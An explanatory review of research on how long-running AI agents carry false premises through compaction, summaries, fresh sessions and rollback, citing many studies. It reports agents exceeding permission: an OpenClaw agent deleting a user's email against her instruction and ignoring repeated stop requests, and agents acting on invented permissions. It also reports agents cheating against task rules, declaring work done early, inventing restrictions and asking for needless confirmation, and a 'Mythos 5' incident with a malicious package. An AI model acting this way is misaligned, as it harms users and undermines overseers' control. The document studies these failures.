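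Self-conditioning makes an agent's later steps less reliable, but a false premise need not. In the sales-database example, every step after the time-zone error was competent. A run can have either problem without the other. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated agent failures from three benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, but it is again unclear what caused what in these observed runs.

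### Bad first moves in a fully known environment

An early choice can also ruin a run when the agent has no false information. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, studied agents that answer questions by following links through a network of facts. They gave each agent a part of the network that contained a route to the answer, and each link always led to the same place.

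Suppose an agent must find the country where a film's director was born. From the film, one link leads to the country of production and another to the director. The first looks closer to the wording of the question, but only the second leads to the answer. An agent that scores links one step at a time may take the first without misreading anything. Its information about the network is correct, but it has misjudged where the link will lead, which is arguably a false belief about the future.

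The main comparison covered three ways of choosing links. Step-by-step choice takes the link with the best immediate score. Beam search keeps the eight best partial routes but still ranks them by adding up immediate scores. Lookahead tries out each link for two steps and compares the total scores. Wang, Wu and colleagues then added their own method, FLARE, which searches ahead more thoroughly.

| Measure | Step-by-step choice | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
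|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

A trap is a link that scores well immediately but leads somewhere much worse than an available alternative. The researchers compared success by the position of the first error. Step-by-step choice and beam search rarely recovered from early errors, while lookahead recovered more often wherever the first error occurred.

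The researchers also set the first move themselves. All the methods performed equally well after a correct first link and failed after a trap. This is good causal evidence that the first move mattered, but the failures follow partly from how traps are defined, since some cut off every route to the answer. The questions also need few links, typically two to four in one of the main datasets, so the first move makes up a large part of the run.

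FLARE works as follows at each decision:

1. A language model proposes up to eight possible actions.
2. The method simulates 16 continuations, each up to three steps long.
3. A language model scores whole continuations by comparing them with one another.
4. Each score counts towards the value of every action in that continuation.
5. The agent takes the action with the highest value, then starts again from the new position.

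To choose which action to explore next in the simulations, FLARE adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried:

Q + 1.4 × √(ln N / (n + 1))

Here Q is the action's average score so far, n is the number of times FLARE has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the current position. After ten visits, an action with an average of 0.6 from eight tries gets 1.31, while one with an average of 0.5 from two tries gets 1.73. FLARE tries the second action next, so low early scores do not rule it out.

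Taking one real action at a time limits the harm from a bad forecast, because the agent can change its plan after seeing the result. In ALFWorld, a simulated household with 200 test tasks, FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time, compared with 73.5% for a similar search that committed to a whole plan and 61.3% for an agent without search. But a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%, a difference from FLARE of less than one task. This weakens the paper's claim that agents need explicit planning at each decision.

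Wang, Wu and colleagues prove a limit on what looking ahead can achieve. In some environments, an agent that looks k steps ahead in a run of H steps loses at least R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋, where R is the largest reward for a single step. With 50 steps and a lookahead of two, the loss in those environments is at least 16R.

The method also needs a way to simulate what an action will do. If the simulation contains a false premise, looking further ahead will not expose it. At step 3 of the sales-database example, an agent that assumed local time would predict a successful conversion with matching totals.

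### A false count in the model's own history

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) came closer to planting a premise. Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, processed a series of records and began each reply with the number of records so far. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. In new runs, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's replies at around step 100, so that 101, for example, became 111.

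In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false count, and 16 to 20 steps later its count was still exactly 10 too high. It could in principle have found the mistake by counting the messages in its prompt. As in the sales-database example, each later step was correct given the one wrong value. However, the task required the model to carry the number forward, so continuing from its last reply was natural.

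When Serval stated the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. A single correction was less reliable in a harder version of the test, where irrelevant text before each message made the model miscount without any planted error. Of 15 runs that went wrong and then received one reminder, five never returned to the true count, four returned but later relapsed, four returned and stayed correct to the end, one recovered only briefly, and one ended too soon to judge. Repeating the reminder at every step prevented all counting errors. In Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5, a reminder about scope similarly lost much of its effect after the model took three more steps.

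These results come from one small model on an artificial task. The reminders were always right because the experimenter's software had access to the true count. An agent in real use would need some other reliable source for its reminders.

### False reports about completed actions

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a planted premise on recent models, in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code. They froze each run just after the agent first changed an app's data. They then independently varied whether the tool's message reported success or failure and whether the change was actually in the database. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each of the four combinations.

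| Message to the agent | Task success with the change present | Task success with the change absent |
|---|---|---|
| "Succeeded" | 48.9% | 28.5% |
| "Failed" | 38.5% | 45.4% |

The task success rate was 17 percentage points lower after a false report of success than after a true report of failure, and 10 points lower after a false report of failure than after a true report of success. The task and the rest of the history were the same within each comparison, so the difference came from the report.

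After a false report of success, agents repeated the request in 53% of continuations, compared with 10% when the report was true. Many had apparently found that the change was missing, but this condition still had the lowest success rate. When an action had added a row to a database but was falsely reported as a failure, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again 51% of the time, compared with 4% after a true report of success.

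Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the test on six more models, bringing the total to eight. In six of the eight, the effect of the message depended on the state of the database by the strict standard set in advance. GPT-5 met only a looser standard, and GPT-4o-mini showed no clear effect. Most of the eight belong to the generation trained to reason at length, so reasoning does not seem to protect an agent in this test as it did in the running-sum task. A model can recompute a sum from its prompt, but it has to check the database to discover that an entry is missing.

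Part of the effect may come from how the two messages were worded rather than whether they were true. The failure message explicitly stated that no data had changed, while the success message was usually a brief confirmation. The experiment also doesn't show how often false reports occur. In the unaltered AppWorld runs, all 72 changes reported as successful had been made.

A second experiment started from errors that agents had made themselves while filling in plans, such as a week of meals, on the benchmark AgentCE-Bench. Pakhomov and colleagues collected 319 points at which an agent had entered a wrong value, and edited the history without changing the plan. They then took the next few entries that needed filling or correcting and measured how many were right at the end.

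With the original history, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 got 50.1% of these entries right. When the history falsely showed that the agent had entered the correct value, accuracy fell to 43.7%, even though the correct value was now in view. Nearly two-thirds of the drop came from entries other than the falsified one, and the researchers cannot explain why. A note that identified the error and gave the correct value raised accuracy to 65.8%, compared with 50.6% for an uninformative note of the same length.

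Most of that gain was on the entry the note named. Models may also have given the note more weight because it came as a message from the user, while the false record was part of the agent's own history. In a separate set of runs, a note with only the correct value raised the score by 11.7 points over the original history. A note that identified the false entry without giving the correct value had no clear effect.

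## Gemini playing Pokémon: a false belief kept in summaries

In most of the experiments with planted errors, the model could still see the history that contained the error. A longer run outgrows the context window, so the agent has to work from a summary of what it did. In spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent 813 hours playing the video game Pokémon Blue, many of them searching for an item that the game does not contain. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, set up the run as a live stream. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes his harness and what went wrong.

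### The harness and its records

Gemini had trouble reading the screen, so the harness took information from the game's memory and passed it to the model as text. The model replied with button presses, and the harness added each action to the context. Every 100 turns, the harness replaced the recorded actions with a summary. Every 1,000 turns, the model compressed the existing summaries again. If each compression included the results of earlier ones, then by turn 3,000 the model had rewritten its account of turn 50 four times.

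Gemini also kept a list of goals. Three were ranked primary, secondary and tertiary, and others covered things like exploration and contingency plans. A map recorded every explored tile directly from the game, so the model's guesses could not alter it. Every 25 turns, a second instance of the model, called Guidance Gemini, read the same context, criticised the play and tried to point out hallucinations.

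### The search for the tea

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In FireRed and LeafGreen, two later remakes, the guard wants an item called TEA instead. Gemini had evidently learned about the remakes in training. Several times it became convinced that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it or trying to hand it over.

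*Gemini 2.5* traces such fixations to the goal list and to Guidance Gemini, the critic that was supposed to catch them. The critic had the same context and training as the player, so it probably shared many of its false beliefs. The most serious form is "context poisoning", in which false information about the game gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and summaries, and can take a very long time to undo. In one case the model planned to walk in and out of a house in the hope that a guard elsewhere would move.

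Google does not specify whether the summaries mentioned the tea. The search lasted many hours, probably through several clearings of the action history, so something else must have preserved or restored the belief. The goals and summaries could have done so, but so could the model's training, which was the original source of the belief. If training was responsible, restarting with an empty context would not have removed the belief.

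A second run began on 22 May. The prompt now told Gemini to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game's events and item locations. Gemini avoided several of the earlier hallucinations and finished in 406.5 hours, half the time of the first run. The new prompt can't explain all of the improvement, because the second run also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and a finished harness, whereas Zhang had kept changing the harness during the first. The instruction may also have kept Gemini from using some correct knowledge at a few critical points. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find even fairly simple paths in the same harness.

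### How compaction can harden a premise

Zhang's harness summarised on a fixed schedule. Most coding agents do it when they run short of space, in roughly the following way:

1. The harness tracks how much text the context holds. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual trigger at 90–95% of the window.
2. The harness asks the model, or sometimes a separate one, to summarise the work so far. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 of these requests from widely used agent programs and found that 21 ask for decisions or next steps.
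3. The harness discards the old history and builds a new prompt from its standing instructions, the summary and, in some programs, the last few steps. Some programs also keep the user's request word for word, while others rely on the summary to repeat it.
4. The agent continues. At the next compaction, the model summarises the current context, which consists of the previous summary and the steps since.

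The last step can turn a guess into a stated fact. In the sales-database example, the first summary might still include the caveat that the time zone is a guess from ten rows. By the second compaction the agent is testing its conversion code, so the summary keeps only the conclusion. If the agent saw the hourly table with its sales after midnight between the two summaries, but didn't recognize what it implied, the table is dropped as well. The third summary then starts from a flat statement with no hedge, source or contrary evidence.

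An agent reading that statement can't tell how the run arrived at it. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* formalizes this by describing the agent's belief after compaction as a mixture of the beliefs it would have held under every history that could have produced the same summary. One such history includes reading the time zone in the database's documentation, and another includes guessing it from ten rows, but the agent has to be equally confident in the time zone either way.

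Summaries often keep the hedge. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) measured how often a claim's verification status disappears, and two strong models judged that summarisers lost it outright in 10–13% of cases. If each compaction carried that risk independently, the status would have a 50–59% chance of surviving five compactions and a 25–35% chance of surviving ten. Programs that compress conversations into stored memories did far worse. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes one such program turning a casual, hedged remark into a confident, dated fact, and an agent then granting access it should have refused. The agent responded to the confident wording and paid little attention to who had made the claim.

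### Tests of whether false beliefs survive

According to Salle and colleagues, most evaluations of compaction measure what the summary retains rather than how well the agent then does its task. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tests whether a false belief survives compaction, which neither measure shows directly. In that study, researchers led a model into an error on a task with a known answer, let it build on the error for several turns, and then compressed the session into a fixed-size memory. In a second session, they told the model what was wrong without giving it the right answer.

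When the memory kept the conclusion but not the data needed to recompute it, the model repeated the error, and stronger models did no better. The model could still correct itself if the memory held the source data, at least until the memory ran out of room. The test does not show how many real memories drop their sources in this way.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a more benign result. Researchers compressed 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length and asked Claude about 20 of them. Claude answered 40% correctly and replied that it no longer had the information for the other 60%. The difference may be that these facts were separate items, so losing one left an obvious gap. When a summary keeps a conclusion without its evidence, the model can still give an answer, and nothing in the summary shows that the evidence is missing.

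Min and Chen studied ordinary runs in which GPT-5.6 Luna worked on 90 AppWorld tasks, three times each, using the compaction prompt from OpenClaw, a popular agent program. A judge model checked whether each summary entry had a source in the tools' output or the previous summary. Among entries recording decisions and remaining work, 38.7% had no source in either. Only 20.5% of these unsupported entries reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3% were still there three summaries later.

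Compaction therefore discards most such entries quickly, but those that survive the first compaction seem more likely to survive later ones. If every entry had the same 20.5% chance of surviving each compaction, fewer than 1% would remain after three. The measured figure was 5.3%, which suggests that an entry that survives the first compaction survives each later one about half the time.

Each summary also contained about four unsupported entries, whether it was the first in the run or a later one. Min and Chen count an entry as supported if the previous summary contained it, so an invention is no longer counted as unsupported once the model copies it into the next summary. The steady count therefore mostly reflects new inventions and doesn't measure how many old ones have accumulated. For this reason, it doesn't contradict *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), which predicts that errors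 will grow faster than the number of compactions because each stored mistake influences the next summary.

In an accuracy check, 90.6% of the unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2% of the supported ones. But a wrong unsupported entry can still make a run fail. Of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, 29 failed when the agent acted on a particular summary entry. No tool output supported 22 of those entries, and three contradicted the output.

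In one task, the user wanted a copy of the previous day's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log had a yes or no for each habit, so the agent should have changed meditation to no. The summary instead recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line. It failed in two of three runs, even though the user's original request was still in its prompt. When Min and Chen removed that decision from the summary, the agent read the request again and succeeded all three times.

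Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested false beliefs about permission. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, worked on synthetic office and coding tasks with a hidden record of what they were allowed to do. On new tasks, 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss-20b's claimed a permission that the record contradicted. Many of these claims came from a withdrawn approval or from a remark by someone with no authority to approve anything.

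Chu then replaced the false sentences with neutral filler and restarted the agent from the moment of compaction. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Chu had not planned the first comparison in advance, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The models also invented restrictions, but removing these had no significant effect in the planned test. The agent asked for needless confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and in 119 without the invented restriction.

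Many of the invented restrictions seem to have come from a vague sentence in the agent's instructions, "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with a sentence explaining where approval requirements come from, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on one set of tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on another.

### Summaries compared with the full history

Min and Chen also compared compaction with keeping everything. They used AppWorld and OfficeBench, a set of tasks with documents, spreadsheets and email. The last column of the table shows their own method, which deletes unsupported entries from each summary before the agent reads it.

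| Average task success | Full history | Summaries | Summaries with unsupported entries removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.1% | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 85.3% | 74.8% | 78.0% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.1% | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 82.1% | 84.2% | 83.2% |

Summaries lowered success in three of the four settings, and removing unsupported entries recovered part of the loss in each. On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna also averaged 18.6 steps with summaries and 12.1 with the full history. Keeping only the most recent history was much worse than summarising, at 53.2%. The conditions were artificial, since the full histories peaked at an average of about 14,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or fewer, and the researchers set the limit low to force compaction.

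Salle and colleagues tested much longer runs, in which agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs from scratch or trained small language models. They didn't test agents without compaction, but they varied the token limit that triggered it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the limit was 160,000 tokens or 380,000. At the lower limit, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 out of 1 on reproducing papers at that limit, and about 0.60 when the limit was 260,000 or more.

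Salle and colleagues think the newer models coped partly because they could reread their work in saved files after each compaction. This helps an agent make progress, but a false premise built into the files also survives compaction. None of the other methods reliably beat an ordinary summary. Letting the agent look things up in a complete copy of the history on disk made little difference to the two newer models' scores on the papers and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to about 0.24.

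Some developers now train models to summarise. *CompactionRL* (2026) makes the summary part of the run during reinforcement learning, so the model learns to write summaries that help it finish the task. *RECAP* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the reward arrives only at the end, after many more actions and perhaps further compactions, so it is a poor measure of any one summary. Such training will discourage a false premise only if the premise makes runs fail.

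### What compaction loses

Losing history can help an agent. Gemini tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, so clearing some of the history may have ended some of this repetition. After the second compaction in the Mythos 5 incident, the model more readily acknowledged that its target might be real. But a summary can also omit correct information. In one run described in *Slipstream* (2026), an agent had narrowed a question to three candidates, and the summary left out the correct one. The agent never recovered it and gave a wrong answer.

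A summary can also lose an instruction. This is the usual explanation for what happened in February 2026, when Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw to sort her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages. Willison describes on his weblog a screenshot in which Yue asks the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it is doing, then tells it to stop three times in the next three minutes. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

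Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to her alone. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the database records only that it attempted to delete emails. The commands in the screenshot refer to "old stuff", which suggests that the agent was not trying to delete everything.

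Compaction may not be the only cause. Yue had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to "be proactive", but she said she might have missed some, in a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored later messages, unless the harness was slow to pass them on.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) staged a similar situation 100 times with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted anything before compaction, but when the user sent a message such as "continue" afterward, it deleted email without approval in 30 sessions. The message itself may have caused some of these deletions, because an agent could take "continue" as permission. But the instruction clearly mattered. The agent deleted email in 2 of the 25 sessions where the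 summary kept the instruction (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped it (37%). When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, deletions fell to 13 sessions in 100.

In the wider tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Salle and colleagues found that summaries of 44 real coding sessions kept 81% of users' requirements. Those summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often tell from the files what it is building, but a rule against touching something may exist only in the conversation.

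Repeated compaction makes this worse. The program-building tasks came with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. A rule missing from one summary can't be copied into the next. These omissions did not explain the cheating that Salle and colleagues saw, because it began before the first compaction.

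Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose extracting the user's constraints into a separate list and attaching it to every summary. This raised retention above 90% in their three main settings. The list keeps an instruction from being reworded or forgotten, but it would preserve a mistaken one just as well.

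## Fresh sessions and rollback in long coding tasks

Compaction shortens an agent's history, but a harness can also discard history through a fresh session or a rollback. In a fresh session, the agent starts with an empty context and reads only the task and chosen files or notes. In a rollback, the harness returns the agent, and where possible its files, to an earlier saved state. Both can remove a false premise from the context, but the premise may survive in notes, tests or code.

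### What one session leaves for the next

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, an engineering post from November 2025, describes how Claude can build web applications over many sessions. Without special measures, Claude often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half finished. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, Claude might see in a new session that much of the application worked and declare the job done.

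Anthropic's solution gives the first session its own prompt, which asks it to prepare the project for the others. The first session produces:

- a script that sets up the application so that later sessions can run it
- a progress file that logs what each session has done
- a list of the features the finished application needs, with steps for testing each one, all marked as failing
- a first commit, which is a saved version of the project in Git.

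For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 features.

ZhiKe AI's *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive* reproduces the post's example of how a later session begins. The agent reads the progress file, the feature list and the Git history, starts the server and tests the basic functions. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* explains that this test is meant to catch bugs left by earlier sessions. The agent then works on a single feature and updates the notes for the next session.

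Such a test can catch a broken login page but not a misunderstanding already in the feature list. The first session expands a short request into hundreds of requirements, and every later session treats them as the definition of the job. In a second post, from March 2026, Anthropic describes a newer harness in which a planning agent writes the specification. Its designer told the planner to avoid detailed technical decisions, concerned that a mistake in one would carry over into everything built on it. The planner therefore makes fewer early guesses, but it still has to guess what the user wants.

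### Whether newer models need restarts

The March post also explains why Anthropic had preferred restarts to compaction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed "context anxiety", a tendency to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be the limit of its context window. Compaction didn't fix this, because the same agent continued with a shortened version of the same history. Restarts did, but they used more tokens, caused delays and made the harness more complicated. They also depended on the notes containing enough information for the new session.

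Claude Opus 4.5 mostly stopped showing the tendency, so Anthropic dropped the restarts and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, also from 2026, calls the restarts "dead weight" with Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into one-feature sprints, and the model worked coherently on a music-production program for more than two hours.

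In November, Anthropic reported that even Opus 4.5, running with compaction, could not build a production-quality application from a one-line request. The March harness therefore kept the planner, along with a separate agent that tested the finished program.

These are a developer's reports on its own products, and they don't compare scores for restarts and compaction on the same task. They also concern context anxiety rather than false premises. A model that no longer rushes to finish may still rely on a false premise, so the change in advice provides little evidence about whether restarts help correct one.

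Newer models still pass information between sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to rely on an instructions file called CLAUDE.md for this. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, it now also has memory, artifacts and skills. An early assumption can therefore carry over into a fresh session in more ways.

### What a restart removes from the sales-database run

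Suppose the harness in the sales-database example discards the history after step 31. By then the agent has written its conversion code and seen the hourly table with sales after midnight. The table below compares three ways of discarding the history.

| | Fresh session with notes and files | Restart from the task alone | Rollback to just before step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remark at step 3 and the ten rows behind it | Gone | Gone | Gone |
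| Hourly table with sales after midnight | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Note reading "sale times: New York local" | Stays | Gone | Gone |
| Conversion code and its test | Stay | Gone | Gone |
| Rows already in the new database | Stay | Gone if someone resets the database | Gone if the saved state covers the database |
| Findings from steps 1 and 2 | Stay if noted | Gone | Stay |

In some ways, the fresh session is less suited to catching the error than the old one. The agent reads that the times are local and runs the test, which passes. Its context lacks the ten ambiguous rows and the hourly table, which were in the old context and could have exposed the error. The agent could query the old database again, but nothing suggests that it should.

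A new session may be less committed to the premise, since it hasn't spent thirty steps acting on it, but this helps only if the notes say that the premise was a guess and what it was based on. A note such as "Local time, guessed from ten rows between 14:05 and 17:50, no documentation found" would take a few more words but show the next session what to check.

Another option is to keep the old record where the agent can consult it. Anthropic's hosted agent service stores the full log of a session outside the context window, so an agent can reread what led up to an action. But the agent has to suspect the action before it has a reason to check the log. Salle and colleagues also found that access to a complete history on disk did little to help the newer models they tested.

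### Starting again from the task alone

Withholding the notes as well removes every trace of the premise that the agent itself created. It also discards the good work, as restarting did in Morosini and colleagues' guessing game, so in this case the agent repeats 31 steps.

The new run might make the same guess, because the ten rows are as ambiguous as before. Suppose an agent starting from scratch picks the wrong time zone 30% of the time. Two separate runs would then disagree 42% of the time, and the difference in their daily totals would reveal the problem. Both would be wrong 9% of the time, and comparing them would not reveal the error. If the agent were wrong 75% of the time, both runs would be wrong 56% of the time.

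This comparison works only if the second run has no access to the first run's notes. It would take less compute to repeat only the first few steps, where the premise forms, in a fresh session and compare the conclusions before building on them.

### UltraHorizon and agents that lock on to early patterns

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on tasks where hasty conclusions hurt performance. In three simulated environments, an agent has to discover hidden rules by experiment and gets one chance to submit them. In one, it walks across a grid of letters and has to work out what each letter does. Stepping on an A gains two points if the total number of steps is divisible by three, and otherwise loses one. An agent that steps on two As when the total isn't divisible by three could easily conclude that A always loses a point.

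The best of five models averaged 14.33 points, while 33 human participants averaged 26.52. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, so current models may do much better.

After reading the runs, Luo and colleagues named "in-context locking" as one of two root causes of failure, in which an agent locks on to its initial patterns, assumptions or habits and doesn't adapt. As further evidence, they measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads probability over many possible next words and low when it puts most of the probability on one. In GLM-4.5's runs, the median entropy fell over time, apart from a rise at the end. This is weak support, because entropy would also fall if an agent had worked out the right rules.

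In a more convincing example run, DeepSeek-V3 was studying how alien organisms inherit their colour. A cross produced blue and white offspring, and the agent wrote that this suggested incomplete dominance or co-dominance, where some offspring would show a blend or both colours. After the next cross gave the same result, it wrote that the offspring "confirm" this. Blue is completely dominant over white, which is consistent with blue and white offspring, and the agent had reported no blends. It kept crossing blue organisms with white ones for dozens of steps and wrote nearly the same note each time.

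Luo and colleagues also tested refreshing the context while keeping the agent's notes. When the history nears the limit of the context window, the harness clears everything except the standing instructions and prompts the agent to review its notes. They tried this on GLM-4.5, for which extra steps alone had not reliably helped. On the letter grid, its average score without the refresh peaked at 7.30 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150. In the genetics task, it did best with 25 steps, the smallest number tested.

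The paper describes the refresh as effective but plots its scores without printing the values. It does print tool calls and run lengths. At the largest setting on the letter grid, agents made 260 tool calls with the refresh and 252 without it, while average run length fell from about 97,000 tokens to 67,000 with the refresh. In the genetics task, agents made 433 calls with the refresh and 352 without it, in runs of about the same length.

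The reminder to read the notes may have helped as much as the empty context did. The study's standard set-up drops the oldest messages once there are more than 200, so the agents without the refresh were probably losing their early history too, but they weren't reminded to read their notes. A refresh probably would not have helped DeepSeek-V3, because it had already recorded the wrong rule in its notes as confirmed.

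### Rewinding the agent and its files together

Rollback aims to keep the good work from before a mistake and discard what came after. In August 2026, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, described a system that lets the agent decide when to go back and how far. It works as follows:

1. Each time the model is about to respond, the software saves a checkpoint. This consists of the messages in the model's context and the state of the files in its working folder.
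2. If the agent thinks it is stuck, it can call a tool that lists up to 80 checkpoints. Each entry summarises the model's response, the tools it then used and the files that changed.
3. The agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note to its earlier self, for example about ideas that failed and alternatives to try.
4. The software restores the messages and files from that checkpoint, adds the new note and any from earlier rewinds, and lets the model continue.

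The software restores earlier steps from a log instead of rerunning them, so it does not resend requests the agent made to outside services before the checkpoint.

To test the system, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements that depend on one another. When the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one that fails. The run ends when every requirement passes or when the agent fails the same requirement five times in a row.

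AgentRewind was compared with three other strategies: letting the agent continue from where it was, letting it continue while a monitor blocked actions classified as unsafe, and restarting it in a clean environment with a record of the checking program's earlier feedback.

| Tasks completed | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continue with a safety monitor | 34.1% | 36.2% |
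| Restart with a record of failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The figures are averages over three runs of each task. AgentRewind's lead over restarting was statistically significant for GPT-5.4 but not for the smaller model. Its advantage over the best alternative was modest on short tasks and larger on medium and long ones.

MettleBench suits rollback well because many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo, such as overwriting a source file. The gain was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers built. AgentRewind completed four more of the 89 tasks there than continuing did (83.1% versus 78.7%), while restarting completed 70.8%.

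A paired test is stronger evidence that rollback itself helps. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had ended in repeated failure and resumed each one from two identical copies, letting the agent rewind in one and only continue in the other. Both agents were told that the earlier attempt had failed and that they should try something different. The agents that could rewind rescued 30% of the runs, compared with 8% for those that could only continue.

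One task involved a software library for astronomical images. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair the library and catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. Under every strategy, the outcome depended on one setting in the catalogue program that could overwrite the six files with valid images. The agent that continued overwrote them and then created new malformed files that didn't match the originals. The agent that restarted got the originals back each time but lost its repairs, and after 26 restarts it still hadn't met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent also overwrote the files, but it then returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, with a note about the destructive setting. It kept its repairs and completed the task.

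Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. GPT-5.4's success rate was 87.8% with the full system. It fell to 65.9% when the software restored the files but left the failed attempt in the context, to 51.2% without the note, and to 43.9% when the software restored the context but not the files. The last two rates are below the 62.2% for an agent that never rewinds.

The 43.9% is plausible given what Pakhomov and colleagues found when an agent's history did not match its environment. An agent whose context has been rolled back acts as if its files have been too, and it builds on a state that no longer exists. An agent with no note of an earlier mistake can repeat it, and on MettleBench five identical failures end the run.

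### Finding the right checkpoint

The agent in the astronomy task could see which command caused the damage. A false premise is harder to locate because the first visible problem often appears long after it. Suppose the agent in the sales-database example notices a problem at step 31 and returns to step 10, just before it wrote the conversion code. Its remark from step 3 is still in the restored context, so it will probably write the same code again.

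Going back a fixed distance wouldn't solve this. Given the typical delay in the failed terminal runs, an agent that went back five steps at the first sign of trouble would often land after the decisive error. Restarting from the beginning would undo any error the agent made itself, but it would also lose all the good work. Nor would a restart help an agent like Mythos 5, whose false premise was in its instructions.

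On MettleBench, the program describes the unmet requirement but doesn't name the command that caused the failure, so the agent has to work that out. In one task, the agent must recover colleagues' deleted work from a repository and erase leaked passwords from its history. Erasing the passwords permanently deletes any work that no branch points to. An agent told that the colleagues' work is missing might return to the point where it searched for that work, even though the erasure caused the damage. Zhuang and colleagues report how often agents completed the tasks, which does not show how often they chose the right checkpoint.

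The AgentRewind paper acknowledges that its method relies on outside checks to show that a run has stalled. Every check passed in the original sales-database run, so the agent would have had no reason to rewind. Restoring an earlier state might have saved 35 of 95 multi-agent runs, but that would also have depended on such a check.

The note can also carry the wrong belief back. If the agent blames its conversion formula, it will tell its earlier self to use a different one, and will again fail to question the time zone. A correct note could be very effective because it arrives before the agent has committed to anything, as the early warning did in the replays of Mythos 5's GitHub attack.

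### Actions that rollback cannot undo

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working folder. It can't reverse a network request, a payment or a message, because their effects are on computers it doesn't control. Returning Mythos 5 to an earlier step, for example, would not have removed its malicious package from the outside systems that had installed it.

Rollback can even lead an agent to repeat such an action. Suppose an agent pays an invoice at step 20 and then rewinds to step 15. Its restored context has no record of the payment, so it may pay again. The only protection is the agent's note about what went wrong, if it mentions the payment. A log of outside actions that the harness keeps and never rolls back would be safer, since it doesn't depend on what the agent remembers to write down.

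AgentRewind's rollback is also incomplete inside the working folder. It leaves files containing secrets as they are. If the folder is itself a Git repository, as in two of the 82 MettleBench tasks, AgentRewind restores the working files but not the repository's history, so commits the agent made after the checkpoint remain.

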